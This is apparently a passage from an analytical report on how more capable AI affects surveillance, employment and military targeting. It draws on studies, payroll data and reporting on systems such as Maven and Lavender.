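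License plate readers, a simpler technology, cause similar mistakes. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) describes a February case in Arkansas in which a camera misread a couple's plate and police held them at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby was alone in the back of the car.

### What governments are known to use

Police use of face recognition and its harms are well documented, but there is much less public evidence that governments use language models to watch people. One example comes from a Financial Times article quoted at length in Schneier's *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026). Older video tools offered a few dozen preset searches. Newer ones let an officer type a description, such as two men handing each other a bag or a person who changes clothes several times in a day. An official from an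 unnamed European country said the country uses the technology in its cities. The article does not say how accurate these searches are, and even an accurate search for people who change clothes would include many innocent people.

Better AI could do harm without any new cameras, because it makes years of stored footage searchable for behavior that nobody thought to look for when they recorded it. People who attended a meeting in 2023, when no one could have watched all the video, did not know that someone might later be able to search the footage of it.

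The United States has the data and the models for something similar. According to Just Security, the military bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches also reportedly pay for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not included, after a dispute over limits on surveillance and weapons. Just Security does not document the Pentagon running a language model on the data it bought, but cites the unmasking experiments as a warning of what agencies could do. Such work would probably be secret, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

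Ball goes further and argues that pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budget. His article opens with an imagined crackdown in which the US government buys data to identify protesters, uses AI personas to join their group chats and arrests them when they arrive. He says all the technology for this is already in wide use. That is plausible for each part separately, but nobody has shown that the parts work together in real time, and a language model that mixes up two protesters could send the police to the wrong house.

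Even if Ball is right, capability matters because it helps determine the budget that surveillance requires. A national intelligence agency could easily have paid $4 million to unmask a million accounts, so a drop to $308,000 probably changes little for it. The lower price matters more to a small police department. It may matter most to a stalker, who needs to identify only one person but could never have paid an investigator for days of work.

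## When automated tasks become lost jobs

Most jobs consist of many tasks, and AI can usually do some of them long before it can do the rest. An employer whose software can do half of a job may cut staff, but it may also keep them and sell more, or give them other work. *Displacement*, the loss of jobs or hours because AI does the work, therefore depends on customer demand as well as on what the software can do.

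### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the usual model of how automation affects jobs. They treat production as a set of tasks. A firm gives each task to a person or, once the technology exists, to a machine. Automation displaces people from the tasks that machines take over. It also raises productivity, so products get cheaper, customers buy more, and firms need more labor for the tasks that machines can't do. Over time, new technology also creates tasks for people, such as checking what an AI system has written. Workers as a group lose only if displacement outweighs the other two effects.

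Suppose law firms spend ten hours on a will, five on drafting it and five on talking to the client. AI makes the drafting ten times faster, so a will now takes 5.5 hours, or 0.55 times as much labor. If prices fall in step, people buy 0.55^(−ε) times as many wills, where ε again measures how strongly demand responds to price. Employment in will-writing then changes by a factor of

0.55^(1 − ε)

With ε at 0.5, employment falls by 26 percent. At 1, it stays the same because the extra sales exactly offset the hours saved. At 2, it rises by 82 percent. Demand for wills probably responds weakly to price because most people need only one, but companies may buy far more software when it gets cheaper.

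Prices usually fall by less than this, because labor is only part of the cost. If rent, insurance and other fixed expenses make up 40 percent of the price of a will, the price falls by 27 percent instead of 45. Employment then rises by only 3 percent when ε is 2, and it falls whenever ε is below about 1.9. But people who save money on wills spend it on other things, which creates work elsewhere.

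Drafting even faster would now save little time, because talking to the client still takes five hours. Job losses in work like this therefore depend more on how many of the tasks AI can do than on how fast it does them.

### When AI can do the last task

The pattern no longer holds when AI can do the whole job. The table shows how many workers would remain in an occupation that started with 100, if automated tasks cost nothing and prices kept falling in step with labor.

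| Share of the job that AI does | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 71 | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 32 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tenfold rise in employment isn't realistic, because other costs would keep the price up and customers would eventually have as much as they wanted. If demand responds weakly to price, jobs disappear gradually, starting with the first automated task. If it responds strongly, employment grows until AI can do the last task and then collapses, as Amodei describes.

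People who lose a job to AI can move to another as long as AI can't do that one too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend the task model to study how wages change as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as the ability to do every task that people can do. In their model, the economy needs all tasks, and doing more of one can't easily make up for a lack of another. Machines, which count as capital, are spread over the automated tasks, and people do the rest.

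At first, automation raises wages. Machines are plentiful, so handing them another task adds a lot of output and lets people concentrate on work that only they can do. But each newly automated task also spreads the machines more thinly and crowds people into fewer tasks. Eventually there are so few human-only tasks that labor is no longer scarce. With K units of capital and L units of labor, this happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

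K / (K + L)

From then on, a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labor, so the limit is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Their formula gives these wages, with the wage before any automation set at 1:

| Share of all tasks automated | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
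| 87% | 4.4 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 1.0 |

Wages rise almost sevenfold, then fall by about 85 percent while AI takes over another 9 percent of tasks. An economist who looked at wages when 80 percent of tasks were automated would see the highest wages ever recorded.

The table holds the amount of capital fixed, but a growing economy builds more machines, which makes labor scarcer again. Korinek describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), and says wages may fall even without full automation if automation goes too fast. He and Suh simulate the race in four scenarios.

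| Scenario | What AI takes over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | They keep rising, along with output growth of about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
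| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but some stay human for a long time | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

These illustrate a mechanism, and the 5 and 20 years come from a guess the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. Everyone in the model keeps working, so pay collapses without a rise in unemployment. A single household owns all the capital in the model, and it gets much richer as its wages collapse. Real workers mostly own little capital, so the harm would depend heavily on who owned the machines.

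Korinek and Suh also give a reason to doubt that new tasks will always protect workers. They break work down into very small pieces, such as reading a text or deciding whether to try again. A new job, such as writing prompts for an AI system, only recombines old pieces, so an AI that can do all the pieces can do the new job too. But they note that society may prefer people for some jobs, such as priest or judge, even when machines could do them. They find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after full automation became possible.

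### Freelance projects that AI can complete

It is hard to tell from tests of single tasks whether AI is close to doing whole jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

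The index covers only finished projects, so this result doesn't mean that AI can do 41 percent of remote jobs. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and deal with their complaints. And because the client can't tell in advance which projects the AI will do well, someone has to check every project.

Trying an AI before hiring a freelancer is worthwhile only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking the AI's work. Suppose a client normally pays a freelancer $500 for a project and would spend $50 checking an AI's attempt. If the AI does acceptable work with probability p, trying it first saves an average of p × $500 in freelancer fees, so p must be above 10 percent. At 2.5 percent, the client would spend $50 on checking to save an average of $12.50. At 41.3 percent, the average saving would be about $206. If checking cost $300, p would have to exceed 60 percent,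 so even at 41.3 percent the client would hire the freelancer without trying the AI. In thirteen months, AI has probably gone from not worth trying on almost all such projects to worth trying on many of them.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI already reduces employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, as rated with GPT-4, and compared the groups from November 2022 onward, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

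Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no such gap, and employment of those aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

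Fewer young workers got jobs, but they did not lose their jobs more often, and the rate at which they left AI-exposed jobs fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one contrary study from California, where AI-exposed workers with degrees may have been laid off at higher rates.

Job losses among young workers are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people give its Claude models, and on whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with the model. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over had about 10 percent weaker employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, and the effect shrinks steadily with age. In occupations where people mostly work with the model, employment is flat or rising.

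Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained from experience. New graduates have mostly book knowledge. If firms stop hiring them, fewer people will gain experience, and firms may later run short of experienced staff. That harm would not appear in employment figures for years.

The losses are too small to show up in the economy as a whole. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 percent of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. The shortfall therefore comes to little more than 1 percent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread displacement.

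### Interest rates, education and other explanations

The US Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and higher rates make firms hire less. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted the education of people now in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked these explanations by comparing occupations that were equally exposed to each. The table shows the change in employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth. It covers firms that ADP had served since 2018, and the ranges follow from the study's standard errors.

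| What the comparison holds constant | Relative change in employment | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% | −25% to −11% |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8% | −26% to −10% |
| Remote work | −15.2% | −24% to −6% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% | −20% to +1% |
| All of these | −8.0% | −19% to +3% |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap in this test. The jobs hurt most by high rates, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The test is limited because its measure of exposure to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. But the gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which would be unexpected if rates were the cause.

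Education is a more serious problem. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the remainder could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as worse schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' jobs. Or AI may harm those jobs because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the comparison removes part of AI's effect. The data can't show which explanation is right. However, the gap also appears among occupations in which few workers have degrees.

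Exposed occupations were already declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT. Their relative position rose sharply early in the pandemic, then fell back to about its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. It has since fallen roughly another 17 points. If these occupations were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped at the 2018–2019 level.

In ADP's records, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap was only 2 points, and the true figure could well be zero. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than the average employer, so some of the missing jobs may have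 moved to small firms outside the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. ADP supports the Stanford laboratory where they work, though it could review the paper only to protect confidential information.

### Danish firms that adopted chatbots

If AI causes the decline, firms that use AI should hire fewer young people than firms that don't. Researchers can't tell from ADP's anonymous records which firms use AI, but they can from Danish data. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, customer support, journalism and teaching. The economists linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, and compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots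 with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

Adoption had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2 percent. This held even for people who used chatbots every day. Humlum and Vestergaard found that employment fell for young people in exposed occupations, as it had in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use accounted for no more of the decline than other workplaces. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI caused the decline, at least up to 2024.

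They also found some of the new tasks that Acemoglu and Restrepo's model predicts. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 8 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with about 17 percent where employers promoted them. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job. Some chatbot users moved to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few to change the average.

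The records end in December 2024, when AI mostly meant a chatbot that answered questions. A few months later, the best model's time horizon was under an hour. The study therefore can't show how agents that finish whole projects affect employment. Its comparison also misses any effect that adopters and non-adopters share. If managers everywhere hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to improve, or if adopters took customers from their competitors, the two groups might look alike even though AI had changed both. The groups also weren't very distinct, because about 40 percent of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had used them at work.

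### The newest official figures

On December 4, 2026, the US government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). Hourly wages rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent, so the average worker could buy slightly less.

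None of this is clearly due to AI. Rainey quotes one economist who thinks the economy is at or near full employment and has run out of people to hire. Spending on AI also creates jobs, and Rainey credits it with helping manufacturers add 13,000 in November. Unemployment of 4 percent rules out a large loss of jobs across the economy so far, unless most of those affected have stopped looking for work.

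The Budget Lab at Yale looks for subtler changes by tracking the *occupational mix*, meaning how workers are distributed among occupations. The mix should shift away from exposed jobs if AI is replacing people on a large scale. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing a little faster than in the past, but that the change had started before AI came into wide use. It also found no relation between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release as mostly stable. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the Lab's October 2026 analysis still found no clear link between AI and employment. These findings are compatible with the payroll study, because a shortfall of about 1 percent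 of jobs, all among people under 26, would hardly change the mix.

Researchers at several regional Federal Reserve banks have found signs that unemployed people in exposed occupations are having more trouble.

- At the Cleveland Fed, Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations don't lose their jobs faster, but they take longer to find new ones.
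- At the Richmond Fed, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, also found that the chance of finding a job has fallen most in exposed occupations. But in a companion article, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *Aggregate or Structural*, attribute about half of the overall decline since mid-2023 to workers with less exposure. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.
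- The Dallas Fed found job losses only among young workers in exposed occupations, and only a slight effect on total unemployment. It traces them mainly to fewer people going straight into work from outside the labor force, such as students, and not to layoffs.

Employers have been hiring less in general. Researchers William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, cited by CIO Dive, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms keep their staff but recruit few new people. This hurts young people most, because they don't yet have a job to keep. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the employment rate of Americans aged 18 to 24 fell by more than two percentage points, while that of people aged 25 to 64 hardly changed. Slow hiring can explain why young people do worse than older people, but it explains less well why young people in jobs exposed to AI do worse than those in other jobs. It may still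 explain part of that gap, because exposed jobs recruit more of their staff straight from university.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in June to August 2026, when they thought AI use might finally be common enough to have an effect. They compared recent graduates with earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors. Both findings can be right, because a computer science graduate who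 takes a job in a shop isn't unemployed, and losses in a few subjects may not show up in the average for all graduates.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labor markets, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. The two groups estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The decline was measured, but more than half of the 1.5 million is growth that never happened, and nobody knows whether the old trend would have continued without AI. The two groups say that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

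AI could also lower pay instead of employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, estimates that real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. By contrast, the payroll study found fewer young workers and little change in pay, though it counted only base salaries, not bonuses. Edlich and Slok find the largest wage effect among low-paid service workers and none among top earners. That is surprising for a technology that mostly does office work, so something other than AI may be responsible.

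### More code, but few more products

AI has improved most at programming, so displacement should appear there early. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Each developer's number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, did double. People told to double a number can often do it by splitting up their work or lowering their standards. But the share of changes the firm later had to undo did not rise, so at least some of the increase was probably real.

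Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Releases may have risen less than coding activity because AI sped up only part of the work. If coding became 2.8 times faster and everything else took as long as before, a 30 percent rise in releases would mean that coding had been about 36 percent of the work. The rest would be tasks such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it. This is a rough estimate, because it uses the top of the range for the increase in activity, 180 percent, and activity isn't the same as speed.

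The flat downloads matter more for jobs. Each release now takes roughly a quarter less labor. If people don't want more software, firms will eventually notice they are paying for releases nobody needs, and that they could make as many as before with fewer programmers. But downloads are a poor measure of demand for programmers' work, since many programmers write software that only their own company uses. If AI also learns to review and test software, releases could rise much faster, and the number of programmers would depend even more on how much software people want.

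### A delayed threshold or no effect

Amodei's 2025 forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs is still the most alarming. Humlum and Vestergaard note that he also thought unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. They contrast this with Acemoglu's forecast, from the same year, that AI will add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over ten years, or about 0.7 percent in total. The two forecasts don't directly contradict each other, because AI could eliminate jobs without making the economy much more productive. Unemployment is at 4.0 percent, so the early end of Amodei's one-to-five-year range was wrong, but the range runs until 2030. Acemoglu made his forecast before AI agents could complete more than a few of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it may be too low.

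So far, better AI has not led to widespread displacement in the United States. Firms have hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible cause of part of this shortfall, but the shortfall has not grown faster as the models improved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put it at 15 percent in July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's release, and 19 percent in June 2026. It grew by about 0.47 percentage points a month in the first period and 0.36 in the second. If it depended directly on capability, it should have grown faster in the second period, when AI improved enormously.

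AI adoption matches the pattern of job losses somewhat better. In the American states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 19 percent, and the fall is smallest in the states where people use it least. This is weak evidence because the states also differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

The lack of a large effect is good evidence against some forms of displacement but almost no evidence against others. In an occupation where demand responds weakly to price, employment should start to fall when the first tasks are automated. If AI already does a large part of such a job and employment hasn't fallen, either the savings aren't real or firms haven't acted on them yet. In an occupation where demand responds strongly to price, employment should hold steady or grow until AI can do nearly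 everything. A stable job market is therefore consistent with both an approaching collapse and no collapse at all. We can't tell which is coming from total employment, and Korinek and Suh's example shows that we can't tell from average wages either.

More detailed data might show whether employment falls only once AI can do almost all of an occupation's tasks. If there is such a threshold, occupations should reach it at different times, because they differ in how much of the work AI can do. Employment should fall first in the few occupations where AI does almost every task, then in others as the models improve. Experienced workers should begin to lose jobs too, and firms that use AI heavily should cut more staff than their competitors. If AI has no large effect, the employment gap for young workers should stop growing even as AI takes over more of their tasks. To test these predictions, researchers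 would need to know which firms use AI and for what, but American payroll data don't yet include this.

ADP's payroll data don't include freelancers, and a client who gives a project to an AI agent instead of a freelancer doesn't lay anyone off. The work that the Remote Labor Index covers could therefore shrink a great deal before the payroll data showed it.

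## How better AI changes targeting, weapons and crisis decisions

To carry out a strike, an army has to find a possible target, work out what it is, decide whether to attack it, hit it and find out what happened. AI has become good at finding targets, and armies are starting to use it to hit them. People still formally decide whether to attack, but when software proposes targets faster than they can check them, an army has to add staff, strike less often or check less carefully.

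### How software proposes a target

A *decision-support system* proposes targets or courses of action, while a person formally decides. The main American one is Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes its two parts. The first is computer vision software, trained on large amounts of drone and satellite imagery, that picks out vehicles and people in live video. The second is a single screen, built by Palantir, that combines the video with radar, satellite images and text. An officer can use it to follow a vehicle or study the daily routine of the people who drive it.

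Each step can fail. The vision software may mistake a farm truck for a rocket launcher. The screen may attach an intelligence report to the wrong house, or show what a building was used for years ago. *What is Human in Judgment?*, a 2026 study of how much people trust such systems, lists similar tools in Ukraine called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which collect sensor data and recommend actions. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates tools that process intelligence, which save analysts some reading, from tools that recommend targets, which let analysts hand over the decision about who might die. Even when a person makes the final decision, the way a screen presents a recommendation can make it hard to doubt.

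### Lavender and the Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 described a system called Lavender, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to Fortune (2024), Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and it marked up to 37,000 of them as suspects. A second system, the Gospel, proposes buildings to bomb. A former intelligence officer quoted in The Conversation called it "a mass assassination factory".

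According to the excerpt in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists. They did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence, although they knew about 10 percent of its choices were errors. One officer quoted by Common Dreams said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only that it was a man.

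The army disputes this. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database", according to GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*, and it says analysts examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, since a database can contain scores and officers can skip a required check. The error rate and review times come from unnamed officers whose accounts Fortune could not verify, so they are much less certain than results from an outside test, such as the one of Epic's sepsis tool.

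If the figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on the list. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could approve the whole list in about five working weeks. At an hour per person, 100 officers would need about nine weeks. The Israeli army could probably have spared 100 officers, so the short checks were a choice and not just a result of the software's speed.

A more capable model would probably make fewer mistakes, but some of Lavender's mistakes came from its data. Lavender identified suspects partly by their phones, and the officers said it went wrong when a man gave his phone to a relative. A better model would make the same mistake unless it had some other way to tell who was carrying the phone.

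Commanders also choose how many errors to accept, as British police chiefs did with their face recognition program. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) says that the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they lowered the score needed to make the list, and this added 10,000 names, 30 percent of them wrong, the number of people wrongly listed would rise from 3,700 to 6,700 with no change in the software.

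A perfect list would not protect bystanders either. The Conversation describes a third system, called Where's Daddy?, which told the army when a target had come home, often to his family. If an army attacks one person per strike, the expected number of civilian deaths is roughly

strikes × (share of wrong targets + bystanders killed per strike)

In a hypothetical campaign of 1,000 strikes, where 10 percent hit a wrongly identified civilian and every strike also kills three bystanders, 3,100 civilians die. Perfect identification would save 100 of them if the army still made 1,000 strikes, while a rule that halved bystander deaths would save 1,500. When an army bombs people at home, the limits it sets on bystander deaths therefore probably matter more than the accuracy of its target list.

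### Maven in Syria and Somalia

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 meters away, a farm laborer named Barakat was heading home with two friends. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the Airwars investigation, reports that Maven detected their vehicle after human observers had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

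Maven correctly detected a vehicle, which counts as a success by the usual measure of how well the software finds vehicles. But it could not identify the people inside. With worse software, the three men would probably have got home, so in this case a gain in capability led directly to the harm.

Airwars has tracked reported US strikes in Somalia since 2007, and Maven arrived there in December 2017. The figures in the table come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article.

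| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Reported US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If civilian deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes, and about 19 from the higher toll per strike.

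Neither increase was necessarily due to Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that strikes there would not harm civilians. The official who led Maven's integration described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than other American wars of the time. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the Intercept says this makes it almost impossible to isolate AI's role.

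The figures are evidence against the claim that AI made these strikes safer. If Maven had halved the deaths per strike, other factors would have had to raise them about 2.6-fold to produce the toll Airwars recorded. That is possible, but nobody has offered evidence for it. However, the vision software of 2017 was much worse than today's, so a newer system might do better under the same rules.

### The war with Iran

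The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and used Maven on a far larger scale. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

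A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each approval may have taken longer, since planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war and many officers can work at once. To give each target an hour of review, the military would have needed about 42 analysts at work around the clock, which the largest military budget in the world can pay for. Targets that appear during the fighting are harder to review for that long, because a missile launcher, for example, may drive away within the hour.

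Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports on a strike that hit a school in Minab. A Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. We can't tell whether better AI would have saved the school without knowing whether software proposed the site, how old the information was and who checked it. Better vision software might spot a playground, but it wouldn't help if an officer approved an old target list without looking at new pictures.

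Former officials told O'Connor that the targeting systems mostly did what their designers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said the systems produce as many high-value targets as possible but don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. He thinks leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the danger kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz.

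In Iran, faster targeting led to a very large number of strikes in a month, but the war continued. People who expect AI to make war less deadly often assume that faster targeting will shorten wars, and this case is some evidence against that. One war can't show what happens in general, though, and Iran might have held out just as long against a slower campaign.

The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says analysts must know when to question the software's recommendations. That gets harder as the software improves. If it is wrong 10 percent of the time, an analyst who reviews 100 targets a day sees about ten mistakes daily and has good reason to look for them. At 0.1 percent, the analyst sees about one every ten days and will probably stop looking. The total number of mistakes still falls, unless the army responds to the better software by striking far more often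 or dropping the review.

### From remote control to target selection

The simplest attack drones have no autonomy. A pilot watches video from the drone and steers it into the target. This takes skill and a radio link, and a jammer near the target can cut the link in the last few hundred meters.

Software can guide a drone through the last stretch of its flight. The pilot still chooses the target and marks it on the screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this guidance had raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Her estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and hit rates also depend heavily on weather, jamming and the pilot. Some drones avoid jamming without AI by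 trailing a fiber-optic cable.

An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple ones are decades old. Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives at the source. This takes little intelligence because hardly anything else emits signals like an air-defense radar. Better computer vision extends the method to tanks, which can be confused with other vehicles, and eventually to soldiers, who are even harder to tell apart from other people.

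Weapons that choose human targets are much harder to document. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones able to attack without a link to an operator, but did not establish that the drones had picked their own targets. An attack by an autonomous weapon looks the same from the outside as one by a pilot, so public evidence will probably stay poor even if autonomous attacks become common.

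Moving from guidance to target selection requires little new hardware, since the same camera and processor can do both. But following an object that a pilot has marked is far easier than judging whether it is a lawful target. An army losing its radio links to jammers may therefore let the software select targets before it is good at doing so.

### What precision does for civilians

Guidance makes a drone better at hitting what someone aimed it at, but not at picking the right target. This benefits civilians where the drone replaces artillery, because a shell that misses may land on the house next door. It does not protect people like Barakat, whose attackers hit what they aimed at.

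Arkin's case for armed robots depends on where an army uses them. Suppose a weapon recognizes 90 percent of fighters and mistakes 2 percent of civilians for fighters. In a trench area with 950 fighters and 50 civilians, it would select 855 fighters and one civilian. In a town with 50 fighters and 950 civilians, it would select 45 fighters and 19 civilians, so about three in ten of its targets would be civilians. This supports Arkin's advice to keep such weapons for narrow missions in wars between states. It also means that a good record in trench areas would be weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a city.

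Accurate drones are also cheaper per hit. If a $500 drone hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. If $100 of extra electronics raises the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs $800, and $1 million buys 1,250 hits instead of 300. If 5 percent of hits used to kill a civilian, that share would have to fall to 1.2 percent to keep civilian deaths from rising.

The army might not make 1,250 attacks, though. When few enemy vehicles are in range, it may just need fewer drones as they improve. In that case precision reduces harm, as its defenders expect. The danger is greatest when cheap hits lead an army to attack people and places it used to consider not worth a missile. Carlini makes the same argument about phishing.

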